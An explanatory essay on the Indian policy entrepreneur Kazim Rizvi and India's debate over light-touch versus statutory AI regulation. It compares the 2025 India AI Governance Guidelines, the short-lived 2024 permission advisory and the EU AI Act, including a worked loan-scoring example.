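# Kazim Rizvi's case for light-touch AI regulation in India

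## Who is Kazim Rizvi, and what kinds of AI regulation could India choose from?

Kazim Rizvi is an Indian lawyer and policy entrepreneur. In 2017 he founded The Dialogue, a think tank in New Delhi that works on technology policy, including the rules for artificial intelligence (AI). India has debated those rules since 2018, when NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a national AI strategy. Much of the debate concerns light-touch regulation, which relies mainly on existing law, guidance and voluntary commitments and adds few new legal duties. The main alternative is a general AI law from Parliament. India had no such law in June 2026, but officials signalled that month that they might move towards one (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia Pacific region India signals shift on AI regulation*, 2026).

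Opinion in India on AI regulation is too varied to divide neatly into two camps. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) compares the views of government, industry and civil society on whether the country needs new AI rules and what they should look like. Rizvi's think tank brings members of all three groups together.

### Rizvi and The Dialogue

Rizvi came to technology policy from politics and communications. He worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then led energy policy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi, according to Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018). By the time of that interview, he also co-chaired the public policy division of the Indian National Bar Association. A speaker's biography from Berlin Science Week describes him as a widely published columnist on technology,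 public policy and politics and a frequent television commentator.

In the 2018 interview, Rizvi said that "a few frustrated Indians" had started The Dialogue to improve public debate on technology, strategic affairs, sustainability and development. He complained that research, contact with decision-makers and public education were done separately in India. The Dialogue would combine them and write in simple language so that people outside the policy world could follow.

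AI was an early subject for The Dialogue, which released a paper in 2018 on how AI depends on personal data and on data that crosses borders. *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* (Shekar, Sahiba and colleagues, 2023), a broader paper by four of its staff, set out what they called an ecosystem approach. Rizvi did not co-write it.

The think tank has since built a practical tool, the RAISE Index, which companies can use to assess how responsibly they develop and deploy an AI system. It spent about a year and a half building the index with an AI innovation hub in the southern state of Telangana. A speaker for the hub explained the design at India's AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building the Next Wave of AI* (2026). The index combines requirements from the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards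 agency NIST, and guidance from Singapore and the United Kingdom, so that a firm selling in several countries can assess itself once. The assessment also varies with the company's maturity. The partners released the index as a first edition and planned to revise it after pilots and consultation. The speaker cited no pilot results, so it was unclear whether a good score goes with fewer harms in practice.

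Rizvi named no funders in the 2018 interview, saying only that The Dialogue works with government, academia, civil society and industry.

More is on record about The Dialogue's partners and guests. At the 2026 summit, it helped organise a session on institutional AI safety with a research centre at Jindal Global University and a group called Zephara AI. When the government published draft rules on AI-generated content, The Dialogue held a consultation in New Delhi. The guests included law firm partners, practising lawyers, academics and representatives of social media companies, according to a newsletter from Jindal Global University. Rizvi also moderated a summit panel on computing hardware whose speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Heterogeneous Compute for Democratizing Access to AI*, included people from the chipmaker Qualcomm and the network equipment maker Cisco. Companies with a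 stake in the rules have thus regularly taken part in The Dialogue's events. This is ordinary for a body that consults widely, and their attendance is not evidence that they pay The Dialogue.

### What Rizvi has said about AI

Rizvi has spoken about AI in his own name on these occasions, among others:

- On 19 December 2018 the data analytics company Crayon Data published its interview with him on its blog. He answered at length on AI, privacy and data flows, and he had no co-author.
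- On 8 October 2023 he and Kamesh Shekar, the lead author of the ecosystem paper, were speakers in Kyoto at the symposium of GigaNet, an academic network on internet governance. Official captions appear in IGF's *Global Internet Governance Academic Network Annual Symposium* (2023).
- On 20 February 2026 he gave short closing remarks at the summit session on the RAISE Index.

In the interview, which is mostly about data, Rizvi wanted data to move freely across borders, with privacy protection built into AI systems from the design stage. In the 2026 remarks, he urged the audience to try the index and to build in responsible practices "from the beginning by design". He did not discuss on either occasion whether Parliament should pass a general AI law, so placing him in the light-touch camp based on these two texts means inferring a position from his priorities. His staff's papers may go further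 than he has, but their arguments are those of the people who signed them.

### The choices open to a government

A government makes several decisions when it regulates AI and can combine them in almost any way, though people often describe regulation as a single scale from strict to lenient.

At the 2026 summit session, Karna Chokshi, whose company sells AI voice agents, said that about 3,000 small and medium-sized Indian businesses a month use its hiring platform to build an agent that interviews job applicants. Setting one up takes about five minutes. Suppose the government wants to stop such agents from rejecting applicants unfairly.

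A government must first decide how widely its rule should apply. A horizontal AI law, such as the EU AI Act, covers AI across all sectors, so it would apply to the interviewing agent as well as to credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Sectoral regulation leaves oversight to each field's regulator, such as the central bank for lending. Its advantage is expertise, since a banking supervisor already knows how loans go wrong. But recruitment has no comparable regulator, so under a purely sectoral system only general law would apply to the interviewing agent. A government can also regulate one technology or one kind of output, as China did in 2023 with its rules on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

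Regulations also differ in how much they spell out. Principles-based regulation sets the required outcome, such as fair treatment of applicants, and leaves the method to the company. A detailed rule might instead require the company to test the agent every three months on speakers of ten Indian languages and keep the results for three years. Principles stay applicable longer when the technology changes quickly, but they create uncertainty, because a company may learn what "fair" means only when a regulator or court disagrees with its interpretation.

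Software can apply detailed rules, an advantage that critics of such rules tend to overlook. Chokshi complained that small firms struggle when governance requirements come as a 200-page PDF, and proposed turning each requirement into a software component that a business can switch on. The company was already doing this for a mutual fund firm, with a checkbox for each requirement. The method works for an instruction to read out a risk warning before a sale, but much less well for a duty to be fair, because the software company first has to write its own detailed rule for what counts as fair.

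The government also has to choose between binding duties and voluntary ones, and here the vocabulary matters because the terms overlap:

- A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that a company may adopt without any legal obligation to do so.
- Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own standards. Arundhati Bhattacharya of the software company Salesforce gave an example at the summit session: since 2014 an internal office for the "humane and ethical use of technology" has reviewed every product before release.
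- Co-regulation is an arrangement in which industry writes detailed standards and a public authority approves or enforces them. Recruitment firms might draft the test for interviewing agents, for instance, and a ministry might make it compulsory.

Whether self-regulation makes sense depends on why the rules are missing. The Indian legal blog Law and Other Things draws on the scholar Jodi Short's distinction between knowledge gaps and political gaps. Companies can fill the gap well when officials simply know less than engineers, for example about how to measure an agent's error rate on accented speech. When people disagree about the goal itself, Short argues, self-regulation tends to neglect public aims and often ends in regulatory capture, where the industry comes to control the rules meant for it. Whether an employer may screen out applicants by postcode, when postcodes track caste or religion,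 is a political gap of this kind. It is a dispute about rights, and a company has an obvious interest in settling it by what is efficient. Most real AI problems involve both kinds of gap, so it is not much use to judge self-regulation as good or bad in general.

Finally, risk-proportionate regulation places heavier duties on uses that are likely to do more harm. Another panellist at the session, Ankush Sabharwal, described an assistant that helps railway passengers book and cancel tickets. The interviewing agent would carry heavier duties than this assistant, because its mistakes can lose someone a job rather than a train seat. This approach can be combined with any of the others, but somebody has to rank the uses, and companies will argue over the ranking.

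Existing measures combine these choices in different ways. Magzter's *Road to Regulations* contrasts the EU's law with the United Kingdom's framework of February 2024, which covers all sectors but has no statute behind it. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. A summary by the law firm AZB & Partners, *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), describes a mix of new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" tools, which build compliance into the technology. Three months later, the ministry amended its binding rules for online platforms. Platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of a flag, and synthetic material must carry labels and information on its origin, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal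 content* (2026). In finance, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published seven guiding principles for AI, or "sutras", in August 2025, according to The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines* (2026).

| Measure | Reach | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All sectors | Detailed duties that vary with risk | Binding |
| UK framework, 2024 | All sectors | Principles | No statute |
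| India AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | All sectors | Mainly principles | Voluntary |
| Reserve Bank of India's sutras, 2025 | Finance | Principles | Guidance |
| India's amended platform rules, 2026 | Online platforms, including AI-generated content | Detailed duties, with deadlines | Binding |

How strict a rule is does not depend on how widely it applies. The strictest Indian entry, which requires companies to act within three hours, is also one of the narrowest, while the voluntary principles cover the whole economy. Parliament could also pass a horizontal AI law that only required businesses to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and most businesses would barely notice it. An argument for sectoral rules therefore does not establish that rules should be lenient, or vice versa.

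### Who can make AI rules in India

Only Parliament can enact an AI law that applies across sectors and to the whole country. Parliament can also create a new regulator or give an existing one more powers.

After Parliament, MeitY is the most important body for AI regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* describes how NITI Aayog tries to set the agenda through principles and strategies, while MeitY leads on policy and regulation. Companies can legally ignore NITI Aayog's recommendations, but MeitY can issue binding rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000. It used this power to impose the labelling and takedown duties of 2026 without a new Act. A court can strike down a rule that goes beyond what the parent Act allows.

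MeitY also runs the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to build up the country's AI industry, and it presented the 2025 guidelines as a way to advance that programme. The ministry that would police AI companies is therefore also responsible for helping them grow. This gives it a reason to prefer measures that cost the industry little, though its rules are not necessarily weak, as the three-hour deadline shows.

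Sectoral regulators act under their own statutes. The Reserve Bank can tell the banks and other lenders it supervises how to manage an AI model that approves loans, and its directions bind them whether or not India passes an AI law. The Securities and Exchange Board of India has similar authority over brokers and mutual funds. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India regulates matters such as tariffs and service quality, but it only advises the government on licensing. None of the three can write rules for a hospital's diagnostic software or for Chokshi's interviewing agent.

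State governments influence AI companies mainly through what they offer. Telangana's data exchange, for example, gives start-ups access to government data sets in a closed environment, where they can test a system before releasing it. The state can attach conditions to that access, but those conditions apply only to firms that want the data.

The 2025 guidelines rely on these existing laws and regulators, and The Federal questions how well those laws and regulators protect citizens. It cites the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, the main privacy law, which Parliament passed in 2023. The Act came into operation only in November 2025 and already faces a challenge in the Supreme Court.

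## What AI rules does Rizvi propose, and why not a law like the EU's?

Rizvi set out his view of AI law in 2018, when The Dialogue released its working paper on AI and data. In PC-Tablet's *Exclusive Interaction with Mr. Kazim Rizvi, Founding Director of The Dialogue*, he said India should start with a basic set of national guidelines, then amend existing laws and add new frameworks to fill the gaps. He did not argue against a law like the EU's, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act only in April 2021. The Indian arguments about whether to follow it come from other people.

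### Rizvi's argument

His reasoning in 2018 can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. India has no law or policy framework for AI, and no system of standards, checks or oversight.
2. AI could bring large gains in fields from health care to farming. To get them, India needs data to move freely across borders, as Rizvi (2018), in *The Importance of Data in Artificial Intelligence*, also argued.
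3. AI puts privacy at risk and upsets some legal assumptions, so pressure for stricter regulation is inevitable.
4. Regulation should neither stifle innovation nor weaken citizens' fundamental rights.
5. Therefore India should begin with basic guidelines for all AI activity, let them grow into frameworks, and change its laws after that.

Rizvi's conclusion depends on the claim that an early law would be worse than a later one, which he did not defend. Without that claim, someone who accepts that India lacks oversight and that AI threatens privacy could just as well conclude that Parliament should legislate at once. Indian government officials have since defended the claim, warning that an AI statute at this stage could turn out "half-baked" because the field changes quickly and is hard to define, according to Law School Policy Review (2026).

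Starting with guidelines was common. Governments around the world have mostly produced ethical guidelines and transparency rules instead of binding law, as ORF (2025) recounts, and in 2021 all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics.

Rizvi wanted his guidelines to apply nationally to "any AI activity", whether the system was Indian, foreign or a modified version of open-source software. That is a broader scope than the label "sectoral" suggests. He asked for a specific policy framework only for the military, including cyber-defence. This suggests he favoured a common minimum standard for every sector, with changes to particular laws later.

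Rizvi is less clear about what he would make binding. He said that AI activity "should" meet the guidelines, but not what would happen to a company that ignored them. The amended laws would be binding, and he also accepted a binding privacy law in principle. In an interview with Crayon Data, he praised the government for starting a debate with its 2018 data protection bill, but he objected to parts of the bill, including the exceptions to consent and the penalties, and doubted that the new authority would be independent. He suggested certification schemes and privacy seals so that companies could show they complied. He also wanted the state to directly fund selected companies, start-ups and research institutions.

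### Four common arguments for light rules

Indian supporters of light-touch regulation often argue that compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups, that laws go out of date quickly, that existing laws cover many harms, and that sector regulators know their fields best. Rizvi made none of these arguments about AI law in the 2018 interviews, although he came close to two of them.

He did say that start-ups, small businesses and young innovators would suffer most from data localisation rules, which require companies to store data in India. The same reasoning could apply to an AI law. A risk assessment may take a firm of ten people nearly as long as a firm of ten thousand, so it would use a larger share of the small firm's budget. ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank, says India's export competitiveness depends on businesses across the country adopting new technology. If so, the cost to firms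 that use AI matters too.

The evidence here is mainly what businesses say they fear. In 2024 a law firm brought together 20 founders, investors, company lawyers and policy advisers to discuss a government advisory that told companies to seek permission before releasing unreliable models. Mondaq's *A Roundtable on AI Legal Hurdles and Policy Direction for Indian Entrepreneurs* records their concerns but does not measure anyone's costs. About a week later the ministry exempted start-ups, which suggests that a government can protect small firms without giving up rules for large ones. Carvão (2024), in *The Dual Imperative*, calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false one and points to the harm unregulated AI does to society.

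Rizvi observed that advances in Silicon Valley or Bangalore leave governments "playing catch up", but he drew no conclusion about statutes from this. Shekar and three colleagues at The Dialogue went further in its 2023 paper. They noted that the definition of AI adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered predictions, recommendations and decisions but not generated content, so a law that copied it would not have covered generative AI.

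They also described the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government that regulates early does not yet know a technology's effects, while one that waits may find the technology too entrenched to control. This is as much a reason not to wait as a reason not to rush. A legislature can also let officials update the details. Under the EU Act, the European AI Office approves codes of practice and revises the criteria for the riskiest models, as Policy Circle's *EU’s AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* explains.

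Rizvi comes closest to contradicting the third argument, about existing law. He stressed how little India had in place and expected gaps that only new frameworks could fill. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, does argue in the firm's *Regulation of AI in India* that the Information Technology Act and the data protection Act already address many AI risks, and that the greater need is for stronger enforcement. BasisPoint Insight's *Can India's Light-Touch AI Regulation Deliver Brilliance Without the Roulette Risk* says the same two Acts cover only limited aspects of data privacy, digital commerce and cybercrime. Whether existing law is enough largely depends on the harm. Someone who uses a cloned voice to steal money commits a crime under present law, but an employer whose hiring software marks down applicants from certain postcodes may breach neither Act.

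The only sector regulator Rizvi discussed at any length was the Reserve Bank, which he criticized because he thought its order to store payment data in India would deprive AI systems of data. He also said that AI is not "a monolith" and that particular applications would drive change in each sector. That would be a good premise for sectoral regulation, but he was talking about economics.

Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *One Year On from SCHUFA and MeitY* argues directly for sectoral rules, criticising both India's IT ministry and the EU's top court for imposing uniform categories on very different industries. But the 2025 guidelines leave enforcement to sector regulators, according to Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework*. Recruitment has no such regulator, and no equivalent of the Reserve Bank supervises a police force or welfare office that wrongly flags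 someone.

The Prime Minister's economic advisers proposed a specialised AI regulator in a working paper (EAC-PM, 2024). This regulator could cover the gaps and still leave the regulation of lending to the central bank. The advisers also wanted partitions to stop a failure from spreading and manual overrides to keep humans in control.

### The ecosystem approach

The 2023 paper by Shekar and colleagues is far more detailed than anything Rizvi proposed in the interviews. They objected that most guidance on AI risk addresses only developers, and they divided responsibility among developers (who build a system), deployers (who put it to use) and the "impact population" (the people it affects).

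They started from five harms: exclusion, false predictions, copyright infringement, privacy infringement and information disorder, which includes the spread of false content. For each harm, they traced how much each group contributes to it and at what point in the system's life. They then matched principles to those points. Developers have most of the responsibility, across five stages: planning and design, data collection, model building, checking and release. Deployers are responsible for the system in operation, and the impact population for its direct use.

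The same principle can apply differently to different groups. Accountability may mean better internal processes and board supervision for developers, while for deployers it may mean opening their processes to the people affected and answering to them. The four wanted the government to coordinate domestic regulators, cooperate with other countries and work with private companies.

They used an analogy to cooking gas to defend including users. Even if a manufacturer makes a gas cylinder as safe as possible, a household that mishandles it may still cause an accident. The comparison suits a student who copies a chatbot's answer without checking it, but not a person whom a bank's software scores without her knowledge, because she doesn't operate the software. Any law that used this scheme would have to separate people who operate a system from people who are subject to it. Otherwise, it would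 require the second group to take precautions they cannot take.

The approach also differs less from the EU's than it may seem. Shekar and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the EU Act already deals with several kinds of participant. The larger difference is that the Act imposes penalties.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is itself risk-based, though Indian debates often contrast "risk-based" regulation with the EU model. Mondaq's *AI Regulation in a Fragmented World* summarises the Act's main categories. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. It sets strict rules for high-risk systems, including many in health care, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. The main requirement for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure,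 and most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new requirements.

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules. Their developers must document how they trained and tested a model and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The reach of this reporting duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Companies that prefer detailed rules to principles for certainty will therefore not always get it.

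The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%. Small firms face the lower of the two amounts in each case, so the Act makes some allowance for the start-up problem.

The duties take effect in stages. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models in August 2026. The 2024 text scheduled most high-risk duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Supporters of light rules can fairly cite the proposed delay as a sign that the EU legislated before companies and standards bodies were ready.

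Indian commentators disagree about how much India should borrow from foreign AI rules. *Policy Circle* recommends the EU's method of regulating uses, and warns that countries with patchy rules will end up following standards set in Brussels. The technology lawyer Rahul Matthan thinks India already borrows too much. In *AI regulation report*, Matthan (2025) objected that a government report relied on principles from richer countries and that its reasoning would hold Indian AI companies back, even though the report favoured light-touch supervision. A country short of doctors might reasonably accept a less accurate diagnostic tool than Germany would. This argument is weaker for a tool that decides who gets a loan, because the person harmed by an error is seldom the one who benefits from a faster decision.

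### One loan application under both systems

Suppose a bank buys software that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and it gives a shopkeeper a low score. The EU Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Indian law has no equivalent classification, so the shopkeeper would rely on data protection law and the Reserve Bank.

| | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Manages risks, checks its data for bias, documents the system and assesses its compliance before sale | Has no duties specific to AI under statute, but must meet its contract with the bank |
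| Bank | Assesses the effect on fundamental rights, assigns trained staff to oversee the system, keeps logs and tells applicants about it | Needs consent or another lawful ground to use personal data, and must keep the data accurate and complete |
| Rejected applicant | Can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision | Can ask for a summary of the data and correct it; banking rules also entitle her to the main reasons for rejection |
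| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Act | 2.5 billion rupees under the data protection Act, depending on the breach |

If the shopkeeper's score is low because her file lists someone else's unpaid debt, she can have the record corrected in both India and the EU. The two systems differ when the data are accurate but the model is unfair, for instance because it marks down everyone in her district. In the EU, the software company should have looked for that bias before selling the product, and the bank should have considered who might suffer from it. In India, the Reserve Bank's seven principles include fairness, accountability and systems that people can understand, but they are guidance. They also include "innovation over restraint", which a bank could cite in favour of using the model.

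European applicants also have a right under the EU's general data protection law, separate from the AI Act. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a credit agency must give a customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the *Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy* reports. Because the ruling rests on general data protection law, the right extends beyond lending. India's data protection Act contains no such right and will be fully in force only by May 2027, according to Kazia and Kittane (2026), in *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework*.

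India's sectoral approach probably has the best chance of working in lending, because the Reserve Bank could turn its principles into binding directions. Strict rules also have support within industry. In Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?*, the legal director of the delivery company Swiggy proposes independent audits and human oversight for AI used in credit scoring, policing and welfare, and light rules for chatbots and translation. The proposed audits go further than the EU Act, which lets the makers of credit-scoring software assess their own compliance.

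### Voluntary codes, accepted harm and public debate

The main weakness of a voluntary code is that a company can stop following it when it becomes expensive. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, makes this point in the CIVICUS Lens interview *AI Governance* (2026), where he says that without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's own policies. The interview followed a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court that accuse it of failing to warn police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

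Courts can punish carelessness without an AI statute, and the prospect of damages gives companies a reason to be careful. A defender of light rules could therefore cite the lawsuits as examples of existing law at work. But a court acts after the harm, and it has to decide what a careful company would have done without an agreed standard. The case is also little evidence of how often companies keep their voluntary promises in general. Rizvi's certification schemes would help with enforcement only if an independent body did the checks and could withdraw certification.

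Voluntary rules seem weakest when the government itself uses AI. The Wire criticises the 2025 guidelines for creating no enforceable obligations even for high-risk state uses of AI in welfare and policing. A company that treats people badly may lose customers, but a family that depends on food rations cannot switch to another welfare department.

Another criticism of risk-based regulation applies to both the EU and India. A regulator that concentrates on some risks lets other harms through, which Law and Other Things calls "endemic regulatory loss" and warns could end in a crisis. Most schemes count translation software as low-risk, for example, yet a mistranslated dosage can injure a patient. Some loss is unavoidable because no regulator can inspect everything. To find out when its ranking is wrong, a regulator needs reports of incidents from uses it had thought safe. IMA India's *Rules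 of an Unruly Game* reports that the lack of AI-specific rules is useful for low-stakes products but that risk is building up in high-stakes ones, with large differences by sector and firm size.

*Law and Other Things* also objects that self-regulation through standards and guidelines displaces the democratic process. Parliament debates a bill in public, while specialists, many of them from industry, write technical standards in committee. Supporters of the Indian approach can answer that the government did consult, since it published a draft of the 2025 guidelines and, according to Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning*, received over 2,500 submissions. The Federal, however, says that no public debate or consultation preceded the preparatory work, and makes the same criticism of the Reserve Bank's principles.

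*The Wire* also refers to the consultation on the draft guidelines, so it did take place, but its influence is harder to establish. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, and others used it to ask for binding duties on high-risk systems, and the final guidelines contain none. A ministry may have good reasons to reject a submission, but in Parliament it would have had to defend that choice in debate and put it to a vote. The EU has only part of this advantage, because its legislators voted on the Act but left much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

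### Ajay Kumar's case for a comprehensive law

Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, argued in *Regulation.ai@India* (2024) that India should not wait to regulate AI. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, and India took almost five more years to pass its own Act. Kumar feared a similar delay with AI. The dangers he listed include automated cyberattacks, unauthorised surveillance, autonomous weapons, deepfakes that manipulate public opinion, and products designed to be addictive.

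Several of these dangers cross sectors, which favours a general law over a set of sectoral ones. A deepfake can deceive voters, investors and patients, and no sector regulator is responsible for all three. The list is a weaker argument for the EU's model. Criminals who automate cyberattacks would ignore a requirement to file risk assessments, and the EU Act excludes military systems, so it would not cover most autonomous weapons. Addictive design supports Kumar's case better, because identifiable companies make the products and would have to obey the law. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, also want a comprehensive law, but to protect workers, which neither data protection law nor a banking regulator is equipped to do.

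Kumar's point about delay has grown stronger since he wrote. India's data protection Act will be fully in force in May 2027, nine years after the EU's regulation took effect. Rizvi's 2018 plan could face the same delay, because he named no date or event that would move the country from guidelines to law.

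## Did his arguments change as Indian policy developed?

Rizvi's statements on AI with known dates show no change of position and at most a change of emphasis, from data and privacy in December 2018 to responsible AI in general in February 2026. Government policy changed much more in those years. Officials first promoted AI and ruled out a law, then briefly told companies to ask permission before releasing some models. They settled on voluntary guidelines in 2025 and began to talk about legislation in 2026.

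There is no known statement by Rizvi on the 2021 principles, the 2023 announcement that no law was planned, the 2024 advisories, or the draft and final guidelines of 2025. He writes columns and appears on television, so he may well have commented on some of them. The lack of known statements is therefore not evidence that he agreed, objected or lost interest.

### 2018 to 2023: a strategy, some principles and no law

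In the 2018–19 budget speech, India's finance minister asked the think tank NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme. NITI Aayog began trial projects and wrote a plan for building up the industry, according to its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published as a discussion paper on 4 June 2018. A summary by the digital rights group SFLC.in, also titled *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, lists the priority sectors as health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. The strategy also discussed ethics, privacy and security, and NITI Aayog's chief executive promised new research centres and a task force to speed things up.

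Six months later, Rizvi described a similar problem to Crayon Data, though he did not mention the strategy. He said Indians were quick to adopt AI but were not inventing enough of it. He wanted a "Make in India only for AI", a reference to the government's campaign to promote domestic manufacturing. As a remedy, he stressed access to data from abroad.

At the time of the 2018 interview, he worried mostly about personal data. Asked about the next five years, he expected AI to become as ordinary as mobile phones, and he mentioned "ethical and legal concerns" but not fake content. Among other privacy tools, he recommended generative adversarial networks, which can produce artificial records to stand in for those of real people. They can also produce fake faces. The omission is unremarkable for 2018, but policy later addressed the problem when MeitY issued an advisory about deepfakes, five years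 and a week after the interview appeared.

In a February 2021 approach document on responsible AI, NITI Aayog reasoned that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, and that India's diversity, scale and digital divide could make the risks worse. Rizvi had made a similar argument in 2018, when he said that building privacy into AI would help economic growth. The idea was common enough that both could have reached it separately.

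MeitY told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not planning a law on AI, according to Mohanty and Sahu's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Yet in the same year the ministry was promoting a Digital India Act, a proposed general law for the digital economy. Its presentation at meetings with interested groups covered high-risk AI systems and a legal framework for testing their quality, according to Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The two positions are compatible, because a general digital law with a chapter on risky AI is not an AI law. But the ministry had not circulated a draft when Mandal and Rishikaa wrote, so it was not yet clear how strict such a chapter would be.

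The Dialogue's ecosystem paper dates from October 2023, between these announcements and the first advisory on AI models. Shekar and colleagues wrote it without Rizvi, so it cannot fill the gap in his own record.

### The permission rule of March 2024

MeitY's first attempt to control the release of AI models lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024 it told social media companies and other platforms to obtain its "explicit permission" before offering Indian users models that were "under-tested and unreliable". Nachiappan (2024) writes in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that the platforms also had to guard against bias. The ministry suggested a pop-up warning users that a model could be wrong, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

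IAPP notes that an advisory is not binding under Indian law. But ignoring this one was risky for platforms, because MeitY tied it to their existing due diligence duties. A platform that neglects those duties can lose its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what its users post. King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024) describes two posts from 4 March by Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister at MeitY. In one, he wrote that the advisory applied to significant platforms and not to start-ups. In the other, he warned of criminal liability and suggested that companies could lower their risk by asking for permission first.

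On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory without the permission requirement. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, presumes that industry concerns were the reason. In the new version, the ministry told platforms to label models that might be unreliable, moving from approval to disclosure.

Nachiappan sees the reversal as a sign of a nimble government, but it could at least as easily be a sign of poor preparation. The ministry had not explained how much testing was enough, and a short consultation would probably have exposed the problem. The episode shows that Indian policy was not steadily light-touch before 2025. For two weeks, MeitY asked for government approval before release, which the EU AI Act does not require of chatbots.

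### What the 2025 guidelines leave voluntary

Work on a broader framework had begun under an advisory group chaired by the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee looked for gaps in existing law and wrote the draft that MeitY published in January 2025. A separate drafting committee then revised it based on the submissions, and MeitY released the revised version on 5 November, according to Mondaq.

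The drafting committee included Rahul Matthan, who had criticised the January draft for relying on principles from richer countries. The final text includes "innovation over restraint" among its seven principles, but he cannot take sole credit, because the Reserve Bank had published the same seven in August. Matthan (2025) noted in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the document contains a committee's recommendations, which the government may or may not carry out.

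Most of the guidelines' measures for companies are voluntary. Tech Policy Press lists the main ones as internal principles for responsible AI, joint industry pledges, technical standards and self-certification, and concludes that the guidelines "bet on self-regulation". Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, reads the 66-page document similarly and doubts that it should be called regulatory. According to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), IT Secretary S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation at that stage.

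Binding duties still come from existing law, which each regulator enforces in its own field. The guidelines also recommend three national bodies, listed in PIB's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The AI Governance Group coordinates government policy, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group, and the AI Safety Institute provides technical support on safety. The guidelines do not give any of them the power to fine a company.

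The result is close to what Rizvi proposed seven years earlier:

| Question | Rizvi in 2018 | Guidelines of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Basic national guidelines for all AI activity | Seven principles for all sectors |
| Later steps | Amend existing laws and add frameworks to fill gaps | Amend existing laws, and draft new ones if the risks require it |
| Proof of compliance | Certification schemes and privacy seals | Self-certification, technical standards and industry pledges |
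| Enforcement | Not specified for AI; doubted that the planned data protection authority would be independent | Existing regulators, each in its own field |
| State support | Direct funding for selected companies, start-ups and research institutions | Wider access to computing power and data |

Rizvi's proposals match Indian policy most closely in the order of the steps. They may differ most on certification, but Rizvi did not say whether an outside body would issue the seals he proposed.

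He also told Crayon Data in 2018 that a company barred from holding data on race or gender may be unable to find out whether its model is biased on those grounds. This problem applies to the guidelines' principle of fairness. An Indian lender that does not record caste has the same problem. A regulator that wants proof of fairness will therefore have to allow some collection of sensitive data, which privacy law discourages.

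None of this shows that Rizvi influenced the guidelines. Many governments started with principles and left legislation for later, so the ministry had plenty of other models. Matthan's seat on the committee would support a claim that he had influence, but there is no comparable record for Rizvi. Even a submission from The Dialogue to the consultation would be little evidence of influence unless the final text had changed to match it.

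### Rizvi's appearances in 2025 and 2026

On 16 September 2025, seven weeks before MeitY released the guidelines, Rizvi took part in a discussion in the United States about bringing the Global South into an American AI alliance. The organisers also wanted to contain China's technological influence. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, lists the discussion in its profile of him, *Kazim Rizvi*. The subject fits his earlier interest in ties with other economies, but the organisers chose the framing, and the profile does not record his views on regulation.

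According to Digital Watch, Rizvi's closing remarks at the AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026 presented the RAISE Index as India's first tool for measuring readiness for responsible AI. He asked technologists, policymakers and start-ups to share responsibility for preventing unintended harm, and announced more discussions on AI governance.

The most visible change since the 2018 interview is in what he wanted companies to build in "by design", which went from privacy to responsible AI as a whole, including safety, by 2026. His preferred method had hardly changed, since the index, like the privacy seals he once recommended, lets a company show good conduct without being legally required to.

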